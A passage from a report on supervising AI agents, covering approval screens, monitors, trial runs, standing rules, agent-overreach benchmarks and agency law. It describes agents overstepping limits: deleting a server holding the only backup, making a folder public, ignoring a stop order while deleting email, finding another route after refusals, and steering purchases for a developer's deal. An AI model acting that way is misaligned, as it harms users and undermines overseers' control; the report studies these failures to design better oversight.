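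*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

The new file inherits the ancestry of every input, even one the agent used only slightly. The ledger also records when the agent copies a file or gives someone access to it.

Before an action with outside consequences, a monitor computes the combined effect and compares it with the user's restrictions. The verdict is "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to judge, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect breaks a restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. The report file was derived from raw invoice rows, so sending it to the auditor is a violation.

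At the furniture firm, such a ledger could have linked the move of the customer records to the request, two days later, to make the folder public. But the owner would first have had to state that the records must stay private, and the ledger would have had to include what happened inside the supplier's storage service.

Hossain and colleagues designed the approval screen on four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction, so that the reviewer does not have to remember it.
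- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the ledger, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- Combine the pending action and its history into one statement of the consequence. For the invoices, the statement is that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor.
- Link every claim to the recorded events behind it, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

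The screen does not call the action a violation. It leaves that judgement to the reviewer.

### What 80 reviewers approved

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four screens and 12 requests to approve or deny, half of them harmful. The 960 decisions came out like this:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
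|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The benefit of organizing the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

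The fullest screen took about twice as long to answer as the plain one, and scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. Reviewers also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. These drawbacks matter more when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and all the rates stayed the same, a user with the fullest screen would stop about 0.3 more harmful requests per 1,000 than with the plain one, but would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend between four and five more hours answering. The user would probably also miss a larger share of the harmful requests, since people miss rare targets more often. A screen like this makes more sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

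Organizing the facts did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the organized screen and the same number with the plain log. Job length does not seem to be the cause, because across all 12-step jobs they approved fewer harmful requests with the organized screen (13 of 60) than with the log (20 of 60). The numbers are too small to establish the cause, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed when data passes through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

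### When the monitor misses something

All the consequence statements in that study were correct. In real use, a monitor has to find the consequences first, so Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately. In 120 cases with a violation, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. In 120 harmless cases, it gave five false alarms and two unknowns. It caught 95.0% of the violations visible in the request itself and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. Without the record of ancestry, it caught only 60.0% of the cumulative ones.

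They also had the monitor block actions without human review. When someone tried to mislead one agent, it carried out unauthorized acts in 43.3% of runs without the monitor and 5.0% with it. The number of harmless jobs the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. In the runs where someone tried to mislead the agent, the monitor let through about one in ten of the harmful actions the agent proposed, whereas reviewers with the best screen approved about one in four. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but it raises the question of why a person should have to find a clear violation that software has already found.

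If a consequence is missed, the approval screen cannot show it, and a wrong statement could mislead a reviewer more than no statement. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study became more confident when they saw check marks based on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice a false consequence statement. The monitor also needs a full record of what the tools did. It caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations when part of the record was missing.

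### Rehearsing an action

A ledger records what has already happened. To show what a command will do, software can inspect it, try it on a copy, or ask a model to predict the result.

Inspecting a command takes the least computation. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) checked 9,930 commands for errors such as misspelled program names and nonexistent options. The checks took a few thousandths of a second each and caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, but they also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% and caught just as many errors. But these checks only test whether a command will work as written, so a correctly spelled command to delete the wrong folder passes all of them.

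Althoubi also found a way for an edit to go wrong after a user has approved it. Some agents specify an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40–52". If someone adds a line near the top of the file before the agent makes the edit, the agent overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. A shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of the test files. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing failed with an error instead, provided the software required an exact and unambiguous match. An approval screen should therefore show the text that will change, and the software should check that this text is still there before making the edit.

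A trial run gives better evidence about effects. In Wu and colleagues' system, each command runs in an isolated container while software traces the files it reads, the files it changes and the connections it attempts. The software condenses the trace into a report of a few kilobytes and sends it to a reviewer model. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes. Otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

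On 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, agents caused harm in 6.7% with this system and in at least 14.8% with each of six others. Wu and colleagues also paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that had the same request and command. Reviewers that read only text tended to block both or neither. With the trial run, the reviewer could tell them apart, and it wrongly blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. When a model predicted the effects instead of a trial run, harm fell but false alarms did not.

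A model read the reports in these tests, so the tests do not show how well people would use the reports. A trial run also has to stay inside the container. Wu and colleagues cut off its network connection because nobody can take back data once it has left. The report can flag that a command tried to contact a server, but it cannot show how the server would have responded. The reviewer's instructions therefore state that seeing no effect does not prove a command is safe.

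### Forecasts by models

When a trial run is impossible, a model can predict what an action would do. *SafePred* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that operate a computer. The paper reports that predictions from strong commercial models improved both safety and task performance, but weaker models often rated reasonable exploration as high risk.

AI models are still mediocre at predicting how a computer will respond to an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) tested them on 2,170 cases taken from real use of terminals, websites, phones and other software. The best model scored 58.7 out of 100. The score measures how similar the predictions were to the real responses, not the percentage that were correct. Of the five qualities it covers, factual accuracy was the weakest.

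Errors matter more when one prediction builds on another. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent play a text game about household chores, with a model generating the game's responses. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but only 3% of the same sequences of moves worked in the real game. In one case the model accepted a command that the real game does not support, and its later responses were consistent with that mistake, so the simulated success looked convincing.

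Long and colleagues got much better results when the model could consult records of past games and track what had changed. The agent then completed 88% of tasks in the simulation, and 85% worked in the real game. In a second game, about science experiments, the figures were 87.5% and 60%. Their simulator treats anything missing from its current state as unknown rather than absent. The furniture firm's screen should likewise show a disk's contents as unknown when the agent finds no record of them, because the disk may not be empty.

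A wrong forecast can also do harm by making an unsafe action look acceptable, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out. This can happen even when overall accuracy is high. If five actions in 100 are dangerous, a forecaster that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but misses all five. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in real forecasts, which could be fairly accurate overall but miss many of the risky actions. Several models also missed considerably more when they had to forecast beyond the next action.

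Zhao and colleagues then tested whether forecasts made agents safer. When four agents could consult a forecast but were free to ignore it, safety scores on office-style tasks rose for two agents and fell for two. When a forecast of danger blocked the action, all four became safer, but three completed less of their work, and the models processed about six times as much text. In some runs, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks.

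The explanations that came with the forecasts may have contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to one agent with unrelated sentences but kept the decisions to block or allow, the agent's safety score rose slightly and it completed less work. People may read explanations more carefully than that agent did, but the result is a reason to test whether a forecast on an approval screen changes decisions for the right reasons, not only whether it lowers the number of approvals.

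### What no screen can show

Better forecasts would still not reveal a step that the agent has not yet chosen, and an agent may choose differently each time it runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models on 200 multi-step questions. Ten runs with identical input produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. Making the model predictable would not remove all of this variation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that small differences in what a tool returns can change an agent's actions even when it always picks its most likely next words.

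A rehearsal therefore shows only one thing the agent might do. The furniture firm's database move could succeed in every trial run and still fail on the night of the real move because the supplier's network was slow.

Variation between runs can help indicate when an agent is likely to be wrong. When Mehta's agents took no more than two different paths across repeated runs of a question, they answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they took four or more. An agent could rehearse a plan several times and mark the steps where the runs diverged as undecided. Even if the runs agreed, the plan could still be unsafe, since every run might delete the same backup.

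The reactions of people outside the firm are harder to predict. A test in a container can't reproduce how the supplier's account manager would respond, and a simulated manager would only be a guess about a person. But if the contract did not guarantee the discount, the agent could say so on the screen and give the discount's value. The owner would then know how much the firm could lose, though not whether the manager would withdraw the discount.

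### Consent to a stated unknown

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with the missing evidence listed, instead of blocking them automatically. They have not tested this. The software would handle clear violations and people would handle the cases that need judgement, but users would be asked to approve actions whose consequences the software cannot determine.

Such an approval can still be real consent. Suppose the agent had told the furniture firm's owner that it could not read the server's disk, that the disk might hold the only copy of something, that deletion was permanent, and that keeping the server would cost $40 a month. An owner who then said yes would know they were agreeing to delete a disk nobody had looked at. This resembles the drug trial in which the researcher warned of unknown risks.

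The owner knows what is at stake and what the alternative costs. Most owners could see, without knowing the exact odds, that saving $40 is not worth even a small chance of losing the firm's order history. Someone who thinks approval requires understanding could object that the owner has no idea how likely the loss is, but the owner can make this decision without that knowledge.

The agent should also call something unknown only if it could not reasonably find it out. If the agent could have read the disk in ten seconds, saying it did not know the contents would only shift its own job to the owner. Dougherty's principle rules this out because it counts what the agent would have learned by checking.

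The same approach can work for steps the agent has not yet decided on. Before the database move, the agent could have said that it had not decided what to do if the move failed, and that one option would lose up to a day's orders. The owner could have accepted that risk, ruled out the option or asked for a phone call.

An agent that works across several outside services will often have an incomplete record, so it could truthfully warn of unknown consequences for almost everything it does. Users would soon skip these warnings, as they do licence agreements. An agent should reserve them for cases where the possible loss is large and a person's answer could change what happens.

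An owner does not have the right to accept every unknown. If a folder might contain customer records, someone has to check it before the agent makes it public.

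## Do rules set in advance and checks during the work hold?

The furniture firm's owner could set a rule that the agent may never make any storage folder public, so that nobody has to judge a request to open one after answering fifty other prompts. But this works only if people are willing to write such rules and do not make exceptions as soon as the agent proposes something that looks useful.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

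Yan tested standing rules in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted email in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

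One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 had help from a reviewer model, which let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user. The remaining 35 set four standing rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including any price or recipient.

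People asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while people with standing rules blocked 39.6%. Yan estimates the gap at 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. People with standing rules blocked 14.5 points less than those using the design with a reviewer model, but that difference was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most necessary actions go ahead.

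The reason for the poor result lies in the rules people chose. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The overreaching actions in this group ended as follows:

| Rule | Overreaching actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
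| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, versus 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt. Their approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions. For example, 17 of 23 let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group.

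Part of this difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" for private information did not get the request, which left more permissive people to answer it. But that cannot explain why the whole group blocked less, because the group's total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already done the part that needed care, but the experiment did not test this.

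Assignment to groups was also only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, to bring it closer to the others in size, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had standing rules. A bigger limitation is that the session took about 11 minutes and nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

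### Why "ask" is not a limit

These results are evidence against rules that people decline to commit to. They do not show that firm limits protect people less than case-by-case approval, because most participants never set a firm limit. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until a confirmation prompt appears. Whenever someone chose "never", the rule stopped the overreach, but this was guaranteed because the simulation enforced every rule perfectly.

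The clearest example is private information. No necessary action that day involved reading any, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything the user needed. Only 10 people chose that rule. The 23 who chose "ask" approved 32 of 46 requests. If they had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 52.7% of all overreach, closing about two thirds of the unadjusted gap with the people who approved every action.

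People had some reason to hesitate, since the categories were broad and they had to choose rules without knowing what would happen that day. "Never spend money" would have prevented the lounge pass, but also the $35 ride to the airport that the user had requested. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also six of the eleven necessary ones. A narrower rule, such as "book one airport ride for up to $40 and buy nothing else", avoids this problem. The limits proposed for the cloud bill were similarly narrow, but they took more expertise to write.

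Yan suggests that software could help people write narrower rules. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, because otherwise the software could turn a series of approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent permission. The software could also show people, before they choose "ask", how many prompts they are likely to get.

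Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Including the time to set the rules, people spent 129 seconds on decisions instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, because a person sets the rules only once.

Whether the 133 approvals gave the assistant authority is a separate question, because Yan measured overreach against the original task, and users may add to a task as it goes along. If approving an act is enough to authorize it, a user who said yes to "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" authorized the purchase. Even someone who thinks approval requires understanding would find little to object to, since anyone can understand that request.

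But some people approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. The people with standing rules later received 56 requests for overreach that matched something they had said it should never do, and they approved 24. They may have sensibly reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have given in because the request was in front of them. A "never" rule would have enforced their earlier judgement, whereas "ask" let them override it. Which is better depends on whether people judge well in the middle of a task, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that they often don't.

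Participants did not seem to notice the weaker protection. They reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable differences between the groups.

Even a "never" rule written in plain language can fail in real software. To apply such rules outside the simulation, Yan built a program in which a model sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a test with simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It also classified each tool as a whole, so it could not distinguish a harmless use from a dangerous one. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. When the cloud supplier enforces a ban on public folders, the ban does not depend on a model classifying tools correctly.

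### The rules programmers write

Programmers appear to do the opposite. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because it runs whatever code the agent gives it. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, at least 48% of the rule-writers had given up nearly all control over commands.

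These programmers may differ from Yan's participants because of when they write their rules. Yan's participants chose theirs before seeing any prompts, and most kept the decisions for themselves. A programmer can add a rule after weeks of prompts, when the quickest way to stop them is to allow almost everything. Neither habit produces a useful boundary. However, Anthropic's figures do not cover rules that forbid commands, so some of these programmers may also have set firm limits.

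Many software practitioners seem to set rules for an agent in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combines interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about half (50.5%) said they constrained the agent before it started, for example by putting some folders or commands off limits. Asked what they would never allow, 61.7% named access to sensitive data, 56.1% administrator rights and 23.4% deletion. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise found that developers try to prevent problems in advance as well as review the work afterwards.

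These are people's own accounts of what they would do, and Yan's participants show that people who firmly say "never" can still say yes when the request arrives. A third of the practitioners surveyed also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee recalled having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". A limit built into the software would not have depended on that person's resolve.

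Limits can also be too loose. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its technical permissions allowed but the request did not cover.

After one practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. A user who says "Do nothing that requires my password" instead of "Don't open my password file" also rules out routes they have not thought of. This broader refusal works like a standing rule, but the user can write it mid-task with a concrete example in view, which Yan's participants could not do.

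### How often agents stay within the task

An agent that reliably kept to what the user asked would need fewer rules. To measure how well agents do this, Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

Each task has an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of unauthorized actions. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting there from the user's account is on the list of unauthorized actions. An AI judge decides separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything on the list.

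This makes overreach measurable, but the count leaves out any overreach not on the list. The boundary of what the user authorized can also be unclear. When a user asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, the user's agent also included the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human annotator considered the extra details unauthorized, while the model judge did not. The two agreed in 97 of the 100 runs the annotator checked.

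Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, making 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of them, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overreached just as often when they completed the task, in 19.1% of those runs. The test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so only the user's words restrained the agents. The results are therefore a reason to enforce important limits by other means.

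In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure on the agent, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Ordinary pressures included a vague request, a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and a suggestion from someone without authority that the extra action would be helpful. The furniture firm's failed database move was also an ordinary pressure, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would have flagged nothing that night.

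Agents in the test could also message the user, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjusting for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of overreach were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

This is a correlation, so asking may not have caused the restraint. Agents that ask may be more cautious in general. Some tasks may also have made the boundary more obvious, which would make an agent more likely both to ask and to stay within it.

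The simulated user in these tests was also more reliable than a real person would be. It was a model that knew the user's true intention, had the list of forbidden actions with instructions to refuse them all, and never got tired or hurried. Yan's human participants approved 40.3% of overreaching actions even when they reviewed every action in a short session. Runs on AuthorizationBench were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they did not test how a person responds when an agent consults them for the fortieth time that day. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before concluding that asking caused the lower rate.

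### When to check the work

If people can answer only a few questions well, the timing of those questions matters. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked being able to confirm the work only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

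Frequent checks shorten the search and the repair, but each check takes time. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that places checks to minimize the user's total expected time.

A simplified version shows how it works. Let *g* be the chance that a step goes right, and suppose the user checks after every *n* steps. A check takes *v* seconds, inspecting one step takes *d* seconds and redoing one takes *r* seconds. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects *m* steps to find it, and the agent redoes that step and all the later ones, *n* − *m* + 1 in total. The chance that the first error is at step *m* is *g*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *g*). The expected time for each check, including any repair, is therefore:

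*v* + Σ [*g*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *g*) × (*m* × *d* + (*n* − *m* + 1) × *r*)], summed from *m* = 1 to *n*

Suppose a task has eight steps, each with a 90% chance of going right. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 5 seconds and redoing one 20 seconds. If repeated steps always succeed, the expected times are:

| When the user checks | Number of checks | Total time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|
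| After every step | 8 | 100 seconds |
| After every two steps | 4 | 69 seconds |
| After every four steps | 2 | 64 seconds |
| Only at the end | 1 | 79 seconds |

The full model also allows repeated steps to fail and lets accuracy and costs differ between steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for each check.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking video game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. With the model's checks, people finished about 29% sooner when the agent's error came early, but about 4.5% later when it came near the end.

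The experiment compared checks during the work only with a check at the end, so it does not show that they are better than approving every action. The model also considers only the time spent, and it assumes that the user recognizes an error at each check and that the agent can redo any step. Neither assumption holds for the deleted server. After the deletion, the furniture firm's owner would have seen a shorter list of servers and a lower bill, neither of which suggests a mistake, and repeating the step could not have restored the disk. The check has to come before a step like this. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

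The model could also support a form of staged permission, because it can raise its estimate of an agent's accuracy as the agent succeeds and then schedule fewer checks. One participant compared this to a new employee who shows intermediate work until the employer trusts them. But if the user misses errors, the software will count them as successes, overestimate the agent's accuracy, and schedule fewer checks.

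People can check an agent's work and still miss what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent on code that contained a planted defect. They inspected the code, ran tests and sent follow-up prompts, but these checks alone did not show that they had examined the assumptions behind the result. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the available tests passed. Another asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them. A check based on the agent's own idea of what could go wrong is likely to miss whatever the agent overlooked.

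### Approving less and interrupting more

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Problematic actions were less common with plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. This supports arrangements that prevent bad actions over those that depend on someone catching them.

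Experienced users nevertheless seem to rely more on catching problems as they happen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

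Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. If so, a high rate of automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that users are neglecting oversight. Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code's default settings at the time required new users to approve actions manually, so some of the shift may reflect people changing the settings. Users who reached 750 sessions had also chosen to keep using the product, perhaps because it had worked well for them.

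Anthropic used a model to infer from the sessions why people interrupted the agent. The most common reasons concerned the progress of the work. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these corrections may have prevented damage, but the interruption rate does not show how many.

Claude Code also paused its own work to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A choice between approaches may suit users better than a yes-or-no prompt because it shows them an alternative. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

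Watching an agent and interrupting it works best in programming, where people can run the code and often undo a mistake. It works less well when an action takes effect at once or the user cannot see what is wrong. Summer Yue saw OpenClaw deleting her email and told it to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer. Even if the furniture firm's owner had watched the agent open the storage folder to the public, they might not have seen any reason to interrupt. The owner was asleep when the agent switched the shop to the old database.

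## Who answers for results nobody foresaw?

The furniture firm lost a day's orders that night, and someone has to bear the loss whether or not the agent had authority to switch databases. Lawyers separate the question of authority from the question of who bears the loss, though people often expect a user's approval to settle both. A builder with permission to take out a wall may still have to pay for a pipe he carelessly cuts. A shop assistant has no authority to offer a discount against the manager's orders, but the shop may have to honour it if the customer had good reason to believe the offer.

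### What an agent can reasonably believe

American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. In an agency relationship, one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent accepts. The agent then has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. For an act to be authorized, the agent must reasonably believe that the principal has consented to it.

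Lawyers call the authority to take unstated steps "implied authority." Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because the boss stressed urgency and set no price limit.

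The test is what the agent could reasonably believe when it acted, so a bad result does not cancel its authority. A principal who grants wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable choices, even ones the principal later regrets. If the furniture firm had hired a human contractor to cut its cloud bill, the contractor would have had authority to reduce spending even though the supplier then ended the discount.

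Suppose the contractor had also deleted the idle server, and its disk held the firm's only backup. A contractor who knew this could not reasonably have believed that the owner wanted the server deleted, but one who never checked the disk might have, and so might have had authority. Human agents also owe their principals a duty of care, which requires the competence and diligence normal for such work. A contractor who didn't check the disk could therefore have had authority to delete the server and still owe the firm for the lost backup.

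### Approving after the event

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards. This is called ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. Under the Restatement, ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware of this gap.

The owner might wake up to a message from the agent that reads, "Database problem resolved and shop back online. Keep the current setup?" and click yes. The message gives the owner no reason to suspect that orders are missing, so the click is weak evidence of ratification. Anyone who obtains a ratification by misrepresentation also cannot rely on it, so a developer might be unable to use the click in its defence if the message was misleading.

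The result changes if the owner also learns from the message that orders since the previous morning are missing and that the agent cannot tell how many. An owner who then keeps the setup knows that the number of missing orders is unknown, and can ratify despite that. A court may also find ratification if the owner knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but chose not to. People can also ratify by their conduct, for example by knowingly keeping the benefits of a deal, so an owner who never clicked to approve can still be bound.

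Even a well-informed ratification may not settle who pays for the loss. By morning, new orders have come into the old copy of the database, and switching away from it would lose those too. If the owner keeps the copy only to avoid that further loss, a human contractor in the agent's place could not use the ratification as a defence against the firm.

### Why software is not a legal agent

These rules were written for people. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, that person is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

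Desai and Riedl agree that software is not a legal agent. It cannot consent to serve anyone, and the prospect of a lawsuit or lost pay gives it no reason to behave. A careless human contractor could have to pay the furniture firm for the backup, but software has no money, so the firm would have to claim against the company that supplied the agent. That company's terms of service probably disclaim any guarantee that the agent will work perfectly.

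*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and economics to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to software. An AI agent may have information that its user lacks, exceed its authority, serve someone else's interests, or hand work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will be enough. For example, monitoring may fail when an agent works at great speed and scale or does something highly unintuitive.

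Desai and Riedl object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects the third parties agents deal with. They also think software can be easier to control than a person. An agent can buy something only through an interface the seller provides, and the seller can require credentials before accepting an order. The buyer's bank can send an alert about a large purchase or reverse the charge. Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law to identify the problems engineers should prevent, rather than apply it directly to software.

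One such problem is disloyalty. Desai and Riedl describe a user who tells an agent to buy a record player for less than $450. The agent pays $350 for a model that another shop sells for $300, and its developer has a deal with the more expensive shop. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent would have a duty to put the user's interests first, and Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to do the same.

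Their technical remedies work best for purchases. A bank can reverse a payment, but not the deletion of a disk or the exposure of customer records. Interfaces also stop only what someone has configured them to stop. The cloud supplier's interface let the furniture firm's agent delete the server and open the folder because the agent had valid credentials for both.

Desai and Riedl also worry that treating software as a legal agent would help companies escape responsibility. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to give it to him and suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence. The case concerned wrong information from a company's own chatbot, so it does not settle what happens when a customer's agent exceeds the customer's instructions.

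Rida (2025) writes in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that under European law an AI agent has no legal personality, and the user is bound only if the agent acts within a mandate the user gave. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, the other party generally cannot enforce the deal against the user, unless the user made it look as though the agent had authority. The user's remaining claims are against the tool's provider. Rida suggests that the EU's new digital identity wallets could help by carrying a statement such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a shop could check before selling.

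Rida's answer favors users more than the American view of software as a tool does. Under the American view, users cannot disown an agent's purchase just because it misread an instruction. But even on Rida's view, the furniture firm's owner might struggle to prove that the agent exceeded its mandate, because "cut the cloud bill" sets no clear limits on what the agent may do.

### When a party can disown an unexpected action

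The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template that countries can enact, with or without changes. It covers actions that an automated system takes to form or perform a contract.

Article 7 covers attribution, or identifying the person behind an action. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for this. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not have known about each step, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

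Attribution does not decide who is liable. Other rules, such as those on mistake, may still release the user from a contract or entitle someone to compensation. The commission also included an optional rule, Article 8, for countries that want to deal with unexpected actions specifically. It prevents the other party to the contract from relying on an action if, in the light of all the circumstances:

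- the party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

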